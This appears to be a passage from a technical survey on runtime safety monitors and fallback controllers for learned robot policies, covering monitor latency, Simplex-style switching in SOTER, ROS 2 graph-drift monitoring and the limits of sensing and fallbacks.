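Without monitoring, the robot moved its arm while driving in one scenario and dropped a box in the other. When the monitor was running, it rejected both requests, and the robot kept driving to its destination.

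The rules still don't prevent the arm from unfolding while the robot drives. Suppose the arm is folded and the robot is standing still. The rules allow a request to move the arm, and they also allow a navigation request that follows before the arm has moved far enough to count as unfolded. A model checker could find this sequence of two requests from the rules alone.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando also measured how much monitoring slows actions down, using very short actions and an oracle that approved everything. The median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring. With one client and one server, each action took about 5 to 8 milliseconds longer. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. The delay would hardly matter for a five-metre drive, but it could matter for a policy that sends a command every 20 milliseconds. Monitoring should delay a single command less than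 a whole action, which involves several messages, but Paltrinieri and Ferrando did not measure this.

Other designs are faster. Luckcuck and colleagues report that enforcement nodes generated by the RoboSC tool add 33.5 microseconds to a controller cycle on average. That is a 957% increase, but the added time is under 0.2% of a 20-millisecond control period.

### Switching to a safe controller

Guard's only response to danger is to send zeros. The Simplex architecture instead hands control to a second, verified controller. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) made this design available for ROS-style programs. A learned policy can serve as the advanced controller, while a decision module regularly checks whether the robot could leave its safe region before the next check. If so, the verified controller takes over. SOTER also includes a provably safe way to return control to the policy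 once the robot is well inside the safe region.

Suppose a wheeled robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the module checks its distance to a wall every 0.1 seconds. The robot can travel 0.1 metres before the next check and needs another 0.5 metres to brake, so the module must switch to the safe controller at 0.6 metres. The safe controller then brakes and backs away to, say, 1 metre before the policy resumes. The gap between 0.6 and 1 metre prevents rapid switching. The only assumption about the policy is that it obeys the speed limit, which a guard can enforce.

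Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone, in simulation and on real hardware. An off-the-shelf controller overshot at high speed and hit obstacles. A learned controller usually followed a figure of eight but sometimes strayed dangerously. With SOTER, the drone stayed safe even when they put faults into the advanced controller. They assumed fixed, known obstacles, no wind and accurate position estimates.

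The policy can act freely only where the safe controller can provably recover. If the proof covers too small a region, the robot switches to the safe controller too early and too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots with a system that calculates the region for the current situation and chooses among several safe controllers. The system stayed safe under injected faults while running a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour.

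### When the running graph changes

An extracted graph can become outdated while the robot is running. An engineer might start another node from a terminal, or a developer might change a topic without repeating the extraction. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures* (Damera and Baras, 2026) describes a monitor that can find many such changes by comparing the running graph with a model every five seconds. The tool generates both the ROS 2 package and the monitor from that model, instead of extracting the model from existing code.

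The test robot had 11 nodes, including a collision guard that reads laser scans and publishes the final velocity commands. Damera and Baras changed the laser driver to publish on `/scan_raw` instead of `/scan`. From its first check, the monitor reported three broken connections, one of them to the collision guard. In separate runs, it reported a wrong message type and changes to delivery settings.

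However, the monitor could miss the bypass that matters most here. It warns about nodes that are missing from the model, but none of its listed checks covers extra publishers on nodes that are in the model. If the robot's trajectory controller also published directly on the collision guard's output topic, with the same delivery settings, the monitor would report nothing. ROS 2 can list a topic's publishers and their owners, so an engineer could add a check that the motor topic has exactly one publisher.

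The overall status can also hide a new problem. The test robot's status was "warning" before any changes, partly because of command-line tools and missing services, so an unknown node would not have changed it. The monitor only reports problems, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 metres between checks. The guard or the motor interface has to respond faster than that to prevent a collision.

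### Sensing, fallbacks and blocked tasks

The proof about Guard is useful only if Base's readings are accurate. If Base reports an all-clear while someone is standing in front of the robot, Guard forwards the policy's command without breaking any of its rules. In Safe-ROS, the navigation software and the safety agent share a laser scanner, so a single fault could give both wrong data. Benjumea and colleagues intend to use separate sensors and computers in a final version. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* also warns that a widely used way of certifying guards can leave the safety case dependent on the policy.

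A timeout may not detect stale data either. If a camera freezes, the policy can keep sending new commands based on an old image. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which permission to act expires after a fixed time, and new output from the policy cannot renew it.

The robot also needs a safe fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the learned controller's job. For a wheeled robot on a level floor, standing still may be enough, though Benjumea and colleagues warn that the robot might stop beside a hazard. For a drone with a low battery, SOTER's fallback is to land.

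A walking robot is much harder to guard, because it may topple if the guard freezes the joint targets while one foot is in the air. The simulated H1 also falls if its policy node starts too late, so merely withholding the policy's commands is not safe.

The engineer could instead put the guard before the policy and have it set the requested walking speed to zero. The network would still control the robot's balance, so the result would no longer hold for every network, because a bad one could let the robot fall as it comes to a stop. A guard that doesn't rely on the network needs its own balance controller, and someone has to verify that this controller works when it takes over mid-step.

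A guard can also be so strict that the robot can't do its job. A node that always sends zero satisfies all five of Guard's rules. In the Safe-ROS simulation, the safety agent intervened so often that the team had to adjust the path planner. While a stop is active, the interceptor blocks even commands to reverse, so a robot too close to a wall may need someone to move it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most such filters focus on dangers like collisions. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its route within its remaining budget.

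Frequent intervention can affect the policy's later actions too. If a guard changes an action from the Go2's policy, the "previous action" in the next observation is a command the robot never carried out. Training may not have included this mismatch unless the guard was in place.
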